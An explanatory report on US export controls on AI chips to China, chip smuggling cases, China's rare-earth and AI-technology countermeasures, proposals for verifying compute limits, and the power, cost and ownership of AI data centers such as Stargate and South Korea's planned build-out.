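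U.S. restrictions are only partly responsible for China's effort to build its own chip industry. The Big Fund started in 2014, and Hefei was already financing CXMT before the United States seriously restricted chip sales to China. The restrictions had their largest effect on buyers. When Chinese cloud companies could get any Nvidia chip, they had little reason to spend months adapting their software to Huawei's, and fabs that could buy any foreign machine had little reason to test a Chinese one. After the restrictions, Chinese suppliers gained customers that subsidies had not brought them.

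Reuters reports that Chinese chipmakers buy foreign HBM through unofficial channels at several times the normal price, and that Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised their prices by 20 to 50% as memory costs rose. Some of the designers' revenue growth therefore comes from higher prices caused by scarcity.

Epoch AI's projections support the opposing view, that China remains years behind in volume. Epoch projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from domestic suppliers in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, while the compute Nvidia gets from each gigabyte rises from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives a 99-fold gap, so Huawei would make about 1% of Nvidia's compute if it used only Chinese HBM. Even with ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic, it would make about 11%.

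These projections assume that Nvidia keeps to its schedule, that Chinese HBM yields rise no faster than expected and that SMIC gets no better machines. If Morgan Stanley's yield figure is correct, the assumption about yields may be a little pessimistic. But even if CXMT doubled its HBM output in 2028, Huawei would still reach only 2% by the same calculation.

Such a small share may still serve China's stated goal. A supply that no one can cut off is valuable for the army, government computer systems and companies that cannot risk losing access, even if it provides far less compute than American companies have. China does not yet have such a supply, because its fabs rely on imported lithography machines. Epoch AI expects Chinese suppliers will not be able to replace these machines this decade.

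## Export controls and the responses to them

Huawei cannot openly buy high-bandwidth memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, although both companies are South Korean. The United States claims the right to block the sale because the memory is made with American software and machines. It does this through export controls, which are rules that require a government license to send listed goods or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues these rules and decides on license applications.

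The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how a country can use economic networks to gain power over others. Networks of trade, finance and data tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. This power requires a hub that others can't easily bypass, and laws and agencies able to use it. Farrell and Newman also expected other states to respond by building ways around the hubs.

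### How a chip control works

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods with technical thresholds. For AI accelerators, the main threshold is based on total processing performance (TPP). Data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are on the list, and the H100 has a TPP of 15,800. To stop companies from selling many small chips instead of one large one, BIS also lists weaker chips if their performance per square millimeter is high enough.

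Exporters may need a license for a listed chip, depending on where it is going and who will own it. The strictest rules cover Macau and the roughly twenty countries under American arms embargoes (Country Group D:5), including China. BIS reviews most applications to export there under a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses unless the applicant has an unusually good case. It can also put a company on its Entity List, after which exporters need a license to send that company even ordinary American goods.

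The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods made abroad. For example, a Chinese start-up might design an accelerator that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Even if the chip contains nothing from the United States, it counts as a direct product of American technology because TSMC made it with American inspection machines and design software. TSMC therefore needs a license from BIS to ship it to China. TSMC obeys because it could not run its fabs for long if BIS cut off its American machines, parts and software.

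### From speed limits to a worldwide quota

The first broad controls, in October 2022, covered chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, which it could sell in China without a license. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by dropping the test of link speed. Nvidia then made the H20, with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lower band of controls begins for large chips. The H20's memory was faster than the H100's, and because memory usually limits how quickly a chip can serve users, the H20 was much better at serving them than its TPP suggested.

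BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) placed high-bandwidth memory under export controls in December 2024, which is why Huawei now relies on a stockpile of it. In April 2025, BIS also required a license for Nvidia's H20 chip. The administration reversed this in the summer, and Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China, but by then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

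The Biden administration's last major attempt at export controls, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could have bought chips almost freely, while China and the other embargoed countries could have bought almost none. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, each country in between would have had a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, and could have doubled it by giving the United States certain assurances. The rule would also have controlled exports of the parameters of the most powerful closed models.

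A quota limits smuggling even when smugglers aren't caught, because a country can't pass on more chips than it receives. It also treats friendly countries as possible smuggling routes. The American chipmakers' lobby, SIA (2025), called the approach "poorly calibrated" and complained that it required licenses worldwide for mainstream products, regardless of how customers used them. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

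### Selling the H200 to China

In January 2026 the administration loosened its controls on chip exports to China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. Newer chips still face the presumption of denial.

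The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from American customers. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to users in the United States. The buyer must screen its customers, and the chips must first be tested in a laboratory in the United States, which exposes them to the 25% tariff.

The cap still allows large sales. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, it could apply to sell 500,000 in China. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so those chips would provide 57% as much compute as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

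The January rule is also oddly stricter about Chinese companies' data centers abroad than about those in China. A Chinese company can ask for H200s for a data center in China, but BIS will presumptively deny a license for the same chips if they are for its data center in Singapore. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply listed chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operates. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had folded this requirement into its worldwide system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system, exporters began to ask whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS replied a year later, on May 31, 2026, that it had not. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) also let bona fide data centers keep using and servicing the chips they had "until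 further notice".

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

Chinese companies could still rent chips that they could not buy. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that selling computing time through a cloud was not an export, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, that BIS was mapping these rentals after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

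In November, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50) that controls the hardware rather than rental contracts. (Following an executive order, the rule refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI.) An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, in any country, that will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China or another embargoed country. If a data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the license.

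The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), or about 760 H100s. The average accelerator that Nvidia sold in 2026 had 3.9 times the processing power of an H100, so about 200 of them would reach the threshold, and they would fit in three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. The table gives the dates in the rule, and the February date is 90 days after the rule took effect.

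| Provision | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| License for chips used to serve companies from embargoed countries | New exports and transfers, and new rentals above 12 million TPP | From November 19, 2026 |
| Grace period | Data centers that were already providing this much compute to such companies | License needed by February 17, 2027 |
| License for five more countries | Listed chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | From November 19, 2026 |
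| Shipments already on their way | Those that meet certain conditions | 30 days |
| Public comments | The whole rule | Until January 19, 2027 |

BIS chose the five countries because it saw a high risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. Companies with an American parent do not need a license for those countries if the exporter reports the transaction. Microsoft can therefore build in Malaysia without a license, but a Malaysian operator needs one, which gives American cloud companies an advantage in one of the fastest-growing data center markets. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the rule to depress demand for AI computing across Southeast Asia (quoted in 박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). Malaysia was already considering a law to supervise data centers and their use of advanced chips.

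The rule has some gaps. It exempts recommender systems, the software that picks products and videos for users, although a company could run a language model on many of the same chips. Chinese customers could also rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected data centers, which would be too slow for training a large model but good enough for running one. And BIS relies on data center operators to find out who ultimately owns their customers, though operators may lose business if they report the owners truthfully.

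The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. It keeps the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips worldwide and makes it harder for foundries to accept designs from certain countries. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled accelerator unless they can show otherwise. BIS imposed this requirement after TSMC made dies that ended up in Huawei's accelerators, and the new rule leaves foundries fewer ways to rebut the presumption.

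### How chips still reach China

Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). The estimate is rough because nobody reports smuggled chips. A 2025 report by Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number smuggled in 2024 at 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

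Smugglers usually buy servers through a company in a third country and lie to the seller about who the end user is. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others over such a scheme. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and one of the others pleaded guilty in October. On December 8 prosecutors charged a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, with conspiring in the same scheme, which they say sent more than $2.5 billion worth of servers to China (The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026)). Singapore has also brought cases, charging defendants with fraud against the server suppliers. In November it charged a fifth person in a case involving 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). At eight accelerators per server, that would be about 7,300 chips.

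The December indictment describes Shao as working with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. At an illustrative price of $40,000 per chip, that would be about 115,000 chips, more than twice the Diffusion Rule's quota for a whole country. Much of this business may have been legal, because renting the servers to Chinese companies was legal. Prosecutors allege that some of the servers went to China itself. They have not charged Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful.

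US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that they asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. BIS did not put Megaspeed and several affiliates on the Entity List until November 24, 2026. By then, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had admitted to an affair with Megaspeed's former chief executive, whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Singapore's police found no offence by the former executive but barred her from returning.

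Buyers also stockpile when they see a control coming. The Netherlands began to restrict ASML's better DUV machines almost a year after the American rules of October 2022, and in the meantime Chinese fabs bought heavily. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported similar behavior with rented compute on November 12, a week before the rule on data centers took effect. Companies that secured capacity in time have until February to get a license.

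Enforcement has been limited and uneven. In 2024 BIS had a budget of about $190 million to cover every controlled product worldwide, a small fraction of what Megaspeed alone spent on servers. Grunewald and Fist found that one BIS officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Yang (2026) reported in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that even blacklisted buyers had obtained chips. License requirements deter large companies that fear losing American suppliers, but they have much less effect on shell companies set up for a single shipment.

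### What the controls have cost each side

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurement of the cost to American suppliers. It uses supply-chain data to compare American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on its restricted lists with similar suppliers that had no such customers, before and after each listing. Affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict, a combined loss of about $130 billion. Their profits, bank borrowing and employment also fell. They dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed as well, and did not replace them with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

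In a summary for the bank's blog, the economists pointed to signs that Chinese companies had switched to domestic suppliers and to foreign ones that sold similar technology. Switching to foreign suppliers was easier before the foreign direct product rule covered so many goods. The study mostly concerns controls on named companies and predates most of the AI boom, so it is a poor guide to the cost of restricting accelerator exports.

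Losses from export controls on accelerators have been small compared with growth in other markets. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter to April 2025 because it could no longer sell the H20s it had made and ordered, and it lost another $2.5 billion in sales. Its revenue that quarter was still $44 billion. China's share of its revenue fell from 26% in the year to January 2022 to 13% in the year to January 2025, but its revenue from China more than doubled, to $17 billion.

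Chipmakers argue that the damage from export controls comes later. SIA (2024) points out that overseas markets bring in more than 80% of American chip companies' sales, which pay for the research that keeps them ahead. This argument is weaker for Nvidia than for a company with idle capacity, because TSMC's advanced lines are full and Nvidia can usually sell an accelerator to someone else if it can't sell it in China. The argument applies better to makers of chipmaking equipment. China has been one of their largest markets, and the customers they have lost there are now testing Chinese machines.

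The fall in Nvidia's shipments to China can't be used to measure the effect of the controls, because Chinese government pressure to buy domestic chips also contributed to it. *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling*, by Han, Jiang and Mei, has better evidence on the broader question of how technological separation affects Chinese companies. It uses patent citations to measure how far the two countries' technologies had separated in each field. Where they had separated more, Chinese companies patented more but were less productive and had lower market values. This pattern fits a country that works harder to replace what it can't buy and becomes less productive by duplicating existing technology. The data end before the chip controls began, though, and the separation had many causes.

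### Deny the chips, or sell them

American officials defend two conflicting policies. One is to keep advanced chips from China to slow it down. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the November rule by saying that America's best AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). The other is to sell China somewhat older chips so that its developers keep writing software for them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack".

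Nvidia's sales to China currently take few sales from Huawei, which is so short of memory that it would sell nearly every accelerator it can make even if Nvidia's chips were freely available. An H200 sold to China in 2026 therefore mostly adds to Chinese compute. The case for selling assumes that a Chinese company that buys an Nvidia chip will buy one fewer from Huawei. If Chinese memory production catches up, American sales would start to displace Huawei's, and the case would become stronger.

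Selling Nvidia chips to China still preserves one kind of dependence, because engineers who stay with Nvidia's software have less reason to improve Huawei's. But the Chinese government understands this as well as Lutnick does, which is one reason for its orders to buy domestic chips. The H20 was banned and then allowed again within a few months, so any Chinese buyer would be careless to depend on Nvidia without preparing a substitute. Farrell and Newman's theory would predict this response, since a hub loses some of its power when its owner uses that power.

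The choice between denying China chips and selling them also depends on when AI matters most. If the next few years are decisive, as many supporters of denial believe, the benefit to China of half a million extra accelerators now outweighs the leverage American officials might have in 2032 from its reliance on American software. That reliance and the revenue from chip sales matter more if the contest lasts for decades.

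In other countries the two policies fit together better. An executive order of July 2025 told the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, servers, cloud services, models, security and applications for a foreign market, and the government can support the packages it chooses with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. A ministry that adopted such a package would find it expensive to switch to Chinese suppliers, and the United States would know what hardware the ministry had. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest accelerators each.

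BIS (2026) stated two aims in its press release on the November rule: promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology, and keeping sensitive technology from those who would use it against the United States. These aims conflict in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil. The export program is meant to win them as customers, but they now need licenses because BIS does not trust them to keep the chips. A government that dislikes the license requirement can turn to Huawei, although Huawei has few chips to spare for now.

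### China's rare earths and AI technologies

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, metals used to make the strong permanent magnets that electric motors, hard drives and chipmaking machines need. The International Energy Agency estimates that in 2024 China refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths and made 94% of the magnets. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs, China began to require licenses for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks carmakers were short of parts, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week.

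That October, China announced controls closer to the American foreign direct product rule. Companies anywhere would have needed a Chinese license to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the value, and officials would have reviewed applications related to advanced chips case by case. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. China suspended the October measures for a year, and in return the United States suspended a new rule that had extended its Entity List to companies at least half-owned by listed ones.

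China's rare-earth leverage will shrink as China uses it, as America's chip leverage does. In July 2025 the US Defense Department took a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Mines and refineries take years to build, but they are simpler than a leading-edge fab.

China also published draft controls on exports of 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports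 that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The draft still allows remote access, which the United States restricted a month later. A Chinese company that sells its model's answers over the internet keeps the model and earns foreign revenue, whereas renting American chips to a Chinese laboratory helps a rival train its own models. The exemption for open-source releases also suggests that China does not want to lose the foreign users it has won by giving models away. The controls may therefore matter most for Chinese laboratories that move abroad or sell themselves to foreign buyers.

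### Using chips to verify limits on AI

While export controls withhold chips, some researchers want to count them so that countries could check one another's compliance with an agreement to limit AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield et al., 2024) argues that compute is a better target for such checks than data or algorithms, because large data centers are easy to detect, chips come in known quantities from a few factories, and governments can withhold chips in a way that they can't withhold ideas.

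*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, describes a procedure for detecting forbidden training runs. Each chip would regularly store a short fingerprint of the model parameters it was working on. Inspectors would keep a register of large chip purchases, pick a sample of chips and read the stored fingerprints. The developer would hand over a record of how it had trained its models, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to check whether the results matched the fingerprints. A developer could hide a forbidden run only by keeping its chips out of the sample or by faking a training record that still passed this check.

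Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are. Brass and Aarne (2024) describe a method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that cannot leave the hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than 300,000 kilometers a second, so

maximum distance = 300,000 × round-trip time in seconds ÷ 2

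If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away. It could be in Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away and would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because the network may be slow. Late in 2025 Nvidia developed optional software that lets its customers track chips in this general way, which shows that the idea is practical when customers cooperate.

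China objects to such features in American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had hidden tracking or shutdown functions, and Nvidia answered that its chips had no back doors. A treaty would need hardware that neither government suspected the other of using to spy. Engineers would also have to protect the keys against an owner with a laboratory and months to work on a chip.

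A small error in counting chips can hide a large training run. If a country with a million H100-equivalents declared only 950,000, the undeclared 50,000 could perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, assuming each performed 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak. The Diffusion Rule set its threshold for the most powerful models at 10^26. The hidden chips would need a site and roughly 70 megawatts of electricity, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Satellites and grid records might reveal that, although many ordinary factories use as much power.

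Denying chips to China also makes accelerators harder to count. Inspectors could start from TSMC's and Nvidia's sales records as long as nearly every accelerator came through those companies. The more accelerators China makes itself, the more an agreement would depend on Chinese records that outsiders can't now check. A 10% error in Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output would be 88,000 H100-equivalents, more than the hidden run would need.

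## Data centers, electricity and the distribution of compute

Accelerators need a data center to supply them with electricity, so companies and governments usually measure AI projects in gigawatts. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. South Korea's June 2026 plan includes 8.4 gigawatts of data centers by 2029. Whether that is a lot depends on how many accelerators a gigawatt can run and what they cost.

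### From a gigawatt to compute

Stargate, the data center project that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced in January 2025, opened its first site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site's IT power, which feeds the servers and the network between them, at 824 megawatts. The site's eight buildings hold about 50,000 Nvidia accelerators each, or about 400,000 in total, with the combined computing power of 1.02 million H100s.

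Nvidia rates most of these accelerators at up to 1.4 kilowatts. Ordinary processors, network equipment and losses in the racks bring the total to about 2.04 kilowatts per accelerator. Cooling and power conversion add up to 46% more, because Epoch AI expects the whole site to need 1.2 gigawatts. The number of accelerators that a power supply can run is

accelerators = total power ÷ (IT power per accelerator × overhead)

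One gigawatt of total power can run about 336,000 accelerators (1,000,000 kW ÷ (2.04 kW × 1.46)). An announced gigawatt may instead mean IT power alone, which would raise that number by almost half.

| At Abilene's ratios | 1 GW of total power | 1 GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 336,000 | 490,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 850,000 | 1.24 million |
| Capital cost | $26 billion | $38 billion |

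Accelerators account for a little over half of the $38 billion if each Nvidia B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes. Developers commonly budget around $11 million per megawatt for the building and its electrical and cooling equipment, or $11 billion for one gigawatt. That leaves about $7 billion for the rest of the servers and the network. A developer that builds its own gas plant would spend perhaps $3 billion more.

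The total is less certain than it looks in the table. Dividing cost by power gives about $38 billion a gigawatt for nearly every site in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, including Huawei's sites in China, so the costs appear to come from multiplying each site's power by the same assumed cost per gigawatt. In August 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave a higher range of $50 billion to $60 billion a gigawatt, with about $35 billion of it going to Nvidia.

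Electricity is a small part of a data center's cost. At 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, powering a gigawatt of IT equipment would cost about $700 million a year. The $27 billion of computing hardware, written off over five years, costs $5.4 billion a year. Halving the price of power would therefore save about 5% of the yearly cost, while a month's delay with the hardware already in place would waste around $450 million. Builders will therefore pay much more for power if it arrives early.

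### South Korea's 8.4 gigawatts

South Korea's first phase would cost 550 trillion won, or 65.5 trillion won a gigawatt. That was about $42 billion a gigawatt at the exchange rate when the plan was announced and is about $49 billion at the early December rate. The cost per gigawatt is in line with earlier Korean projects. In July 2025 the country's largest planned AI site was a 120-megawatt Samsung center costing about 8 trillion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung to Build the "Heart of South Korea's AI"*. That is about 67 trillion won a gigawatt. The first phase would add the capacity of 70 such centers in three and a half years.

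The 8.4 gigawatts for South Korea's new data centers are probably IT power, given the cost of $42 billion a gigawatt. They would provide about 10 million H100-equivalents with the chips used at Abilene, or about 22 million with the newer chips that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects for that Texas campus, due in late 2028. All the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 came to about 20 million H100-equivalents. If that stock only doubled each year, it would reach 320 million by the end of 2029, and South Korea's new centers would hold between 3 and 7% of it.

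The budget for the second phase is harder to believe. The science minister's plan adds 10 gigawatts by 2035, bringing the total to 18.4 gigawatts and more than 1,000 trillion won (Associated Press of Pakistan's *Science ministry vows quadrillion-won investment in AI data centers*). Subtracting the first phase leaves about 450 trillion won for the second, or 45 trillion won per gigawatt, almost a third less than in the first. Either officials expect costs to fall or they rounded the total down.

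Private companies would pay for nearly all of it. South Korea's presidential office attributes the 550 trillion won to companies led by SK, GS and Naver. *South Korea unveils massive tech projects* (Yang, 2026) reports that SK Group's chairman pledged 1,000 trillion won for 15 gigawatts, about four fifths of the 2035 target. SK also promised 1,100 trillion won for memory fabs. To cover both pledges, SK Hynix would need more than six years of profits at the rate of its record third quarter. The state's own best-known project, the National AI Computing Center in South Jeolla province, costs 2 trillion won (Smart City Korea, 2026), which would buy about 30 megawatts at the plan's prices.

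As with the fabs, the state mainly provides land, permits and power lines. In July, the ministry of science also set up an alliance of agencies and companies to coordinate the 18.4 gigawatts, according to W.Media's *South Korea launches public-private AI data center alliance* (2026). If its overhead matched Abilene's, the first phase could draw 12 gigawatts on a hot day, an eighth of the country's record peak demand of about 97 gigawatts. The new southwestern fabs would need another 6.3 gigawatts.

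Much of South Korea's electricity demand is around Seoul, but its nuclear plants are on the coasts, mostly in the southeast, and its solar farms are concentrated in the southwest. Transmission lines between these regions and the capital face fierce local opposition. The state utility KEPCO took 21 years to finish one 345-kilovolt line in South Chungcheong province, which it switched on in 2025. Building data centers in the provinces, as Bae describes, avoids the need for some of these lines by putting demand nearer the power plants, although solar power in the southwest has the same limits for data centers as for fabs.

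Transmission is therefore likely to be the first constraint in South Korea, followed by chips. In October 2025 Nvidia promised South Korean buyers about 260,000 accelerators, enough for half a gigawatt, but the first phase would need some four million at Abilene's ratios. This gap makes the priority that SK obtained from Nvidia in July 2026 valuable. The companies also need customers. If they have to rely on American AI companies as tenants, South Korea will own the buildings and sell the power, but decisions about most of the compute will be made elsewhere.

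### Where the compute is and who owns it

The United States has most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up there, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, and the remaining 18% in all other countries. Epoch AI gets these figures from customs records of imported chips and servers, plus estimates of domestic production.

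Counting by owner gives American companies a still larger share, since some of their data centers are abroad. The five largest cloud and internet companies held 71% at the end of 2025, and that figure excludes CoreWeave, SpaceX and other American owners. Epoch AI estimates ownership by inferring chip sales from revenue and prices, then dividing them among buyers using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and publishes the middle result, according to its *AI Chip Owners*.

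The owner of an accelerator is often not its user. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google. Oracle owns the accelerators that OpenAI uses in Abilene, and the Emirati company G42 would probably own those that OpenAI would use at the planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. Developers like these use a growing share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled.

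China's share of the world's compute is the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. Using the lowest or highest estimate instead gives China between 8% and 15% of the world total. One sign of smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for China as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems.

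Estimates for single sites come from satellite images. Cooling equipment on the roof or beside a building shows how much heat the chips give off, and permits and company statements help check the estimate. This works well for a site like Abilene, where Oracle confirmed in September that it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts. Epoch AI's figure for the last two buildings is a guess based on the pace of earlier construction.

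Satellite images are much worse at showing which chips a data center contains. On November 1, 2026, Epoch AI listed Huawei's data center in Wuhu, in eastern China, at 97,000 H100-equivalents. Five days later it cut that to 53,000 after concluding that the site held far fewer Ascend 910Cs than it had thought, and many older, weaker chips. Its estimate of the site's power hardly changed.

H100-equivalents also leave out memory and networking. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A country's share of the world's H100-equivalents is therefore only a rough guide to what it can do with its compute.

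### Stargate and the American grid

Data center builders in the United States have chips and money but mainly lack electricity. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could end up with chips and no powered building to put them in. A new data center of several hundred megawatts may wait years for a grid connection, because the utility must first study the effect on the network and then build lines and substations. New power plants also have to wait for connections. In PJM, the grid that runs from New Jersey to Illinois, the price paid to power plants for being available rose from $29 a megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27, and customers pay for it in their bills.

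Stargate's builders have tried to get around the queue, with mixed results. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American sites with more than 9 gigawatts of planned total power. The planned figures below come from that April count.

| Site | Planned total power | Latest known position in 2026 | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Six buildings delivered by September, the last two probably running in November | Grid and on-site gas |
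| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Under construction, nothing running in July | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Under construction, energy supply delayed | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Under construction in April, first building due by October | On-site plant |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Under construction, grid connection not approved in October | Grid |
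| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Under construction in spring | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared by spring | Grid |

About an eighth of the planned power is running, almost two years after the announcement. That is still very fast for construction on this scale. Abilene went from cleared land to 824 megawatts in about 29 months. It is now the third-largest AI data center known to Epoch AI, after SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,246 megawatts) and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana (1,037 megawatts), which Anthropic uses.

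A data center that runs on on-site gas without a grid connection needs spare generating capacity in case its own equipment fails. The Shackelford campus has no public plans to connect to the grid, and Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* lists 2.58 gigawatts of generation there for 1.4 gigawatts of IT power. Part of the difference goes to cooling, and the rest is spare capacity.

Gas also has to reach the site. The developer of a data center in New Mexico planned to generate electricity from gas with fuel cells. ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026) reported in July, citing SemiAnalysis, that trouble with the gas supply could delay the project by one or two years. In September, Oracle sent the developer a "force majeure" notice over the energy delays, invoking a contract clause on events outside a party's control (Wheatley, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of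 New Mexico data center*, 2026). A week before the notice, Epoch AI still projected completion in late 2028.

Federal officials can remove only some of these obstacles. A July 2025 executive order directed agencies to speed up environmental reviews for data centers above 100 megawatts and to offer federal land for them. But states approve most power lines, and towns control zoning. The Wisconsin site may miss its planned opening in the second half of 2027 because the state regulator had not approved its grid connection by October, according to ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026). Lordstown has banned further data centers. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a March Gallup survey in which 71% of American adults opposed an AI data center in their area.

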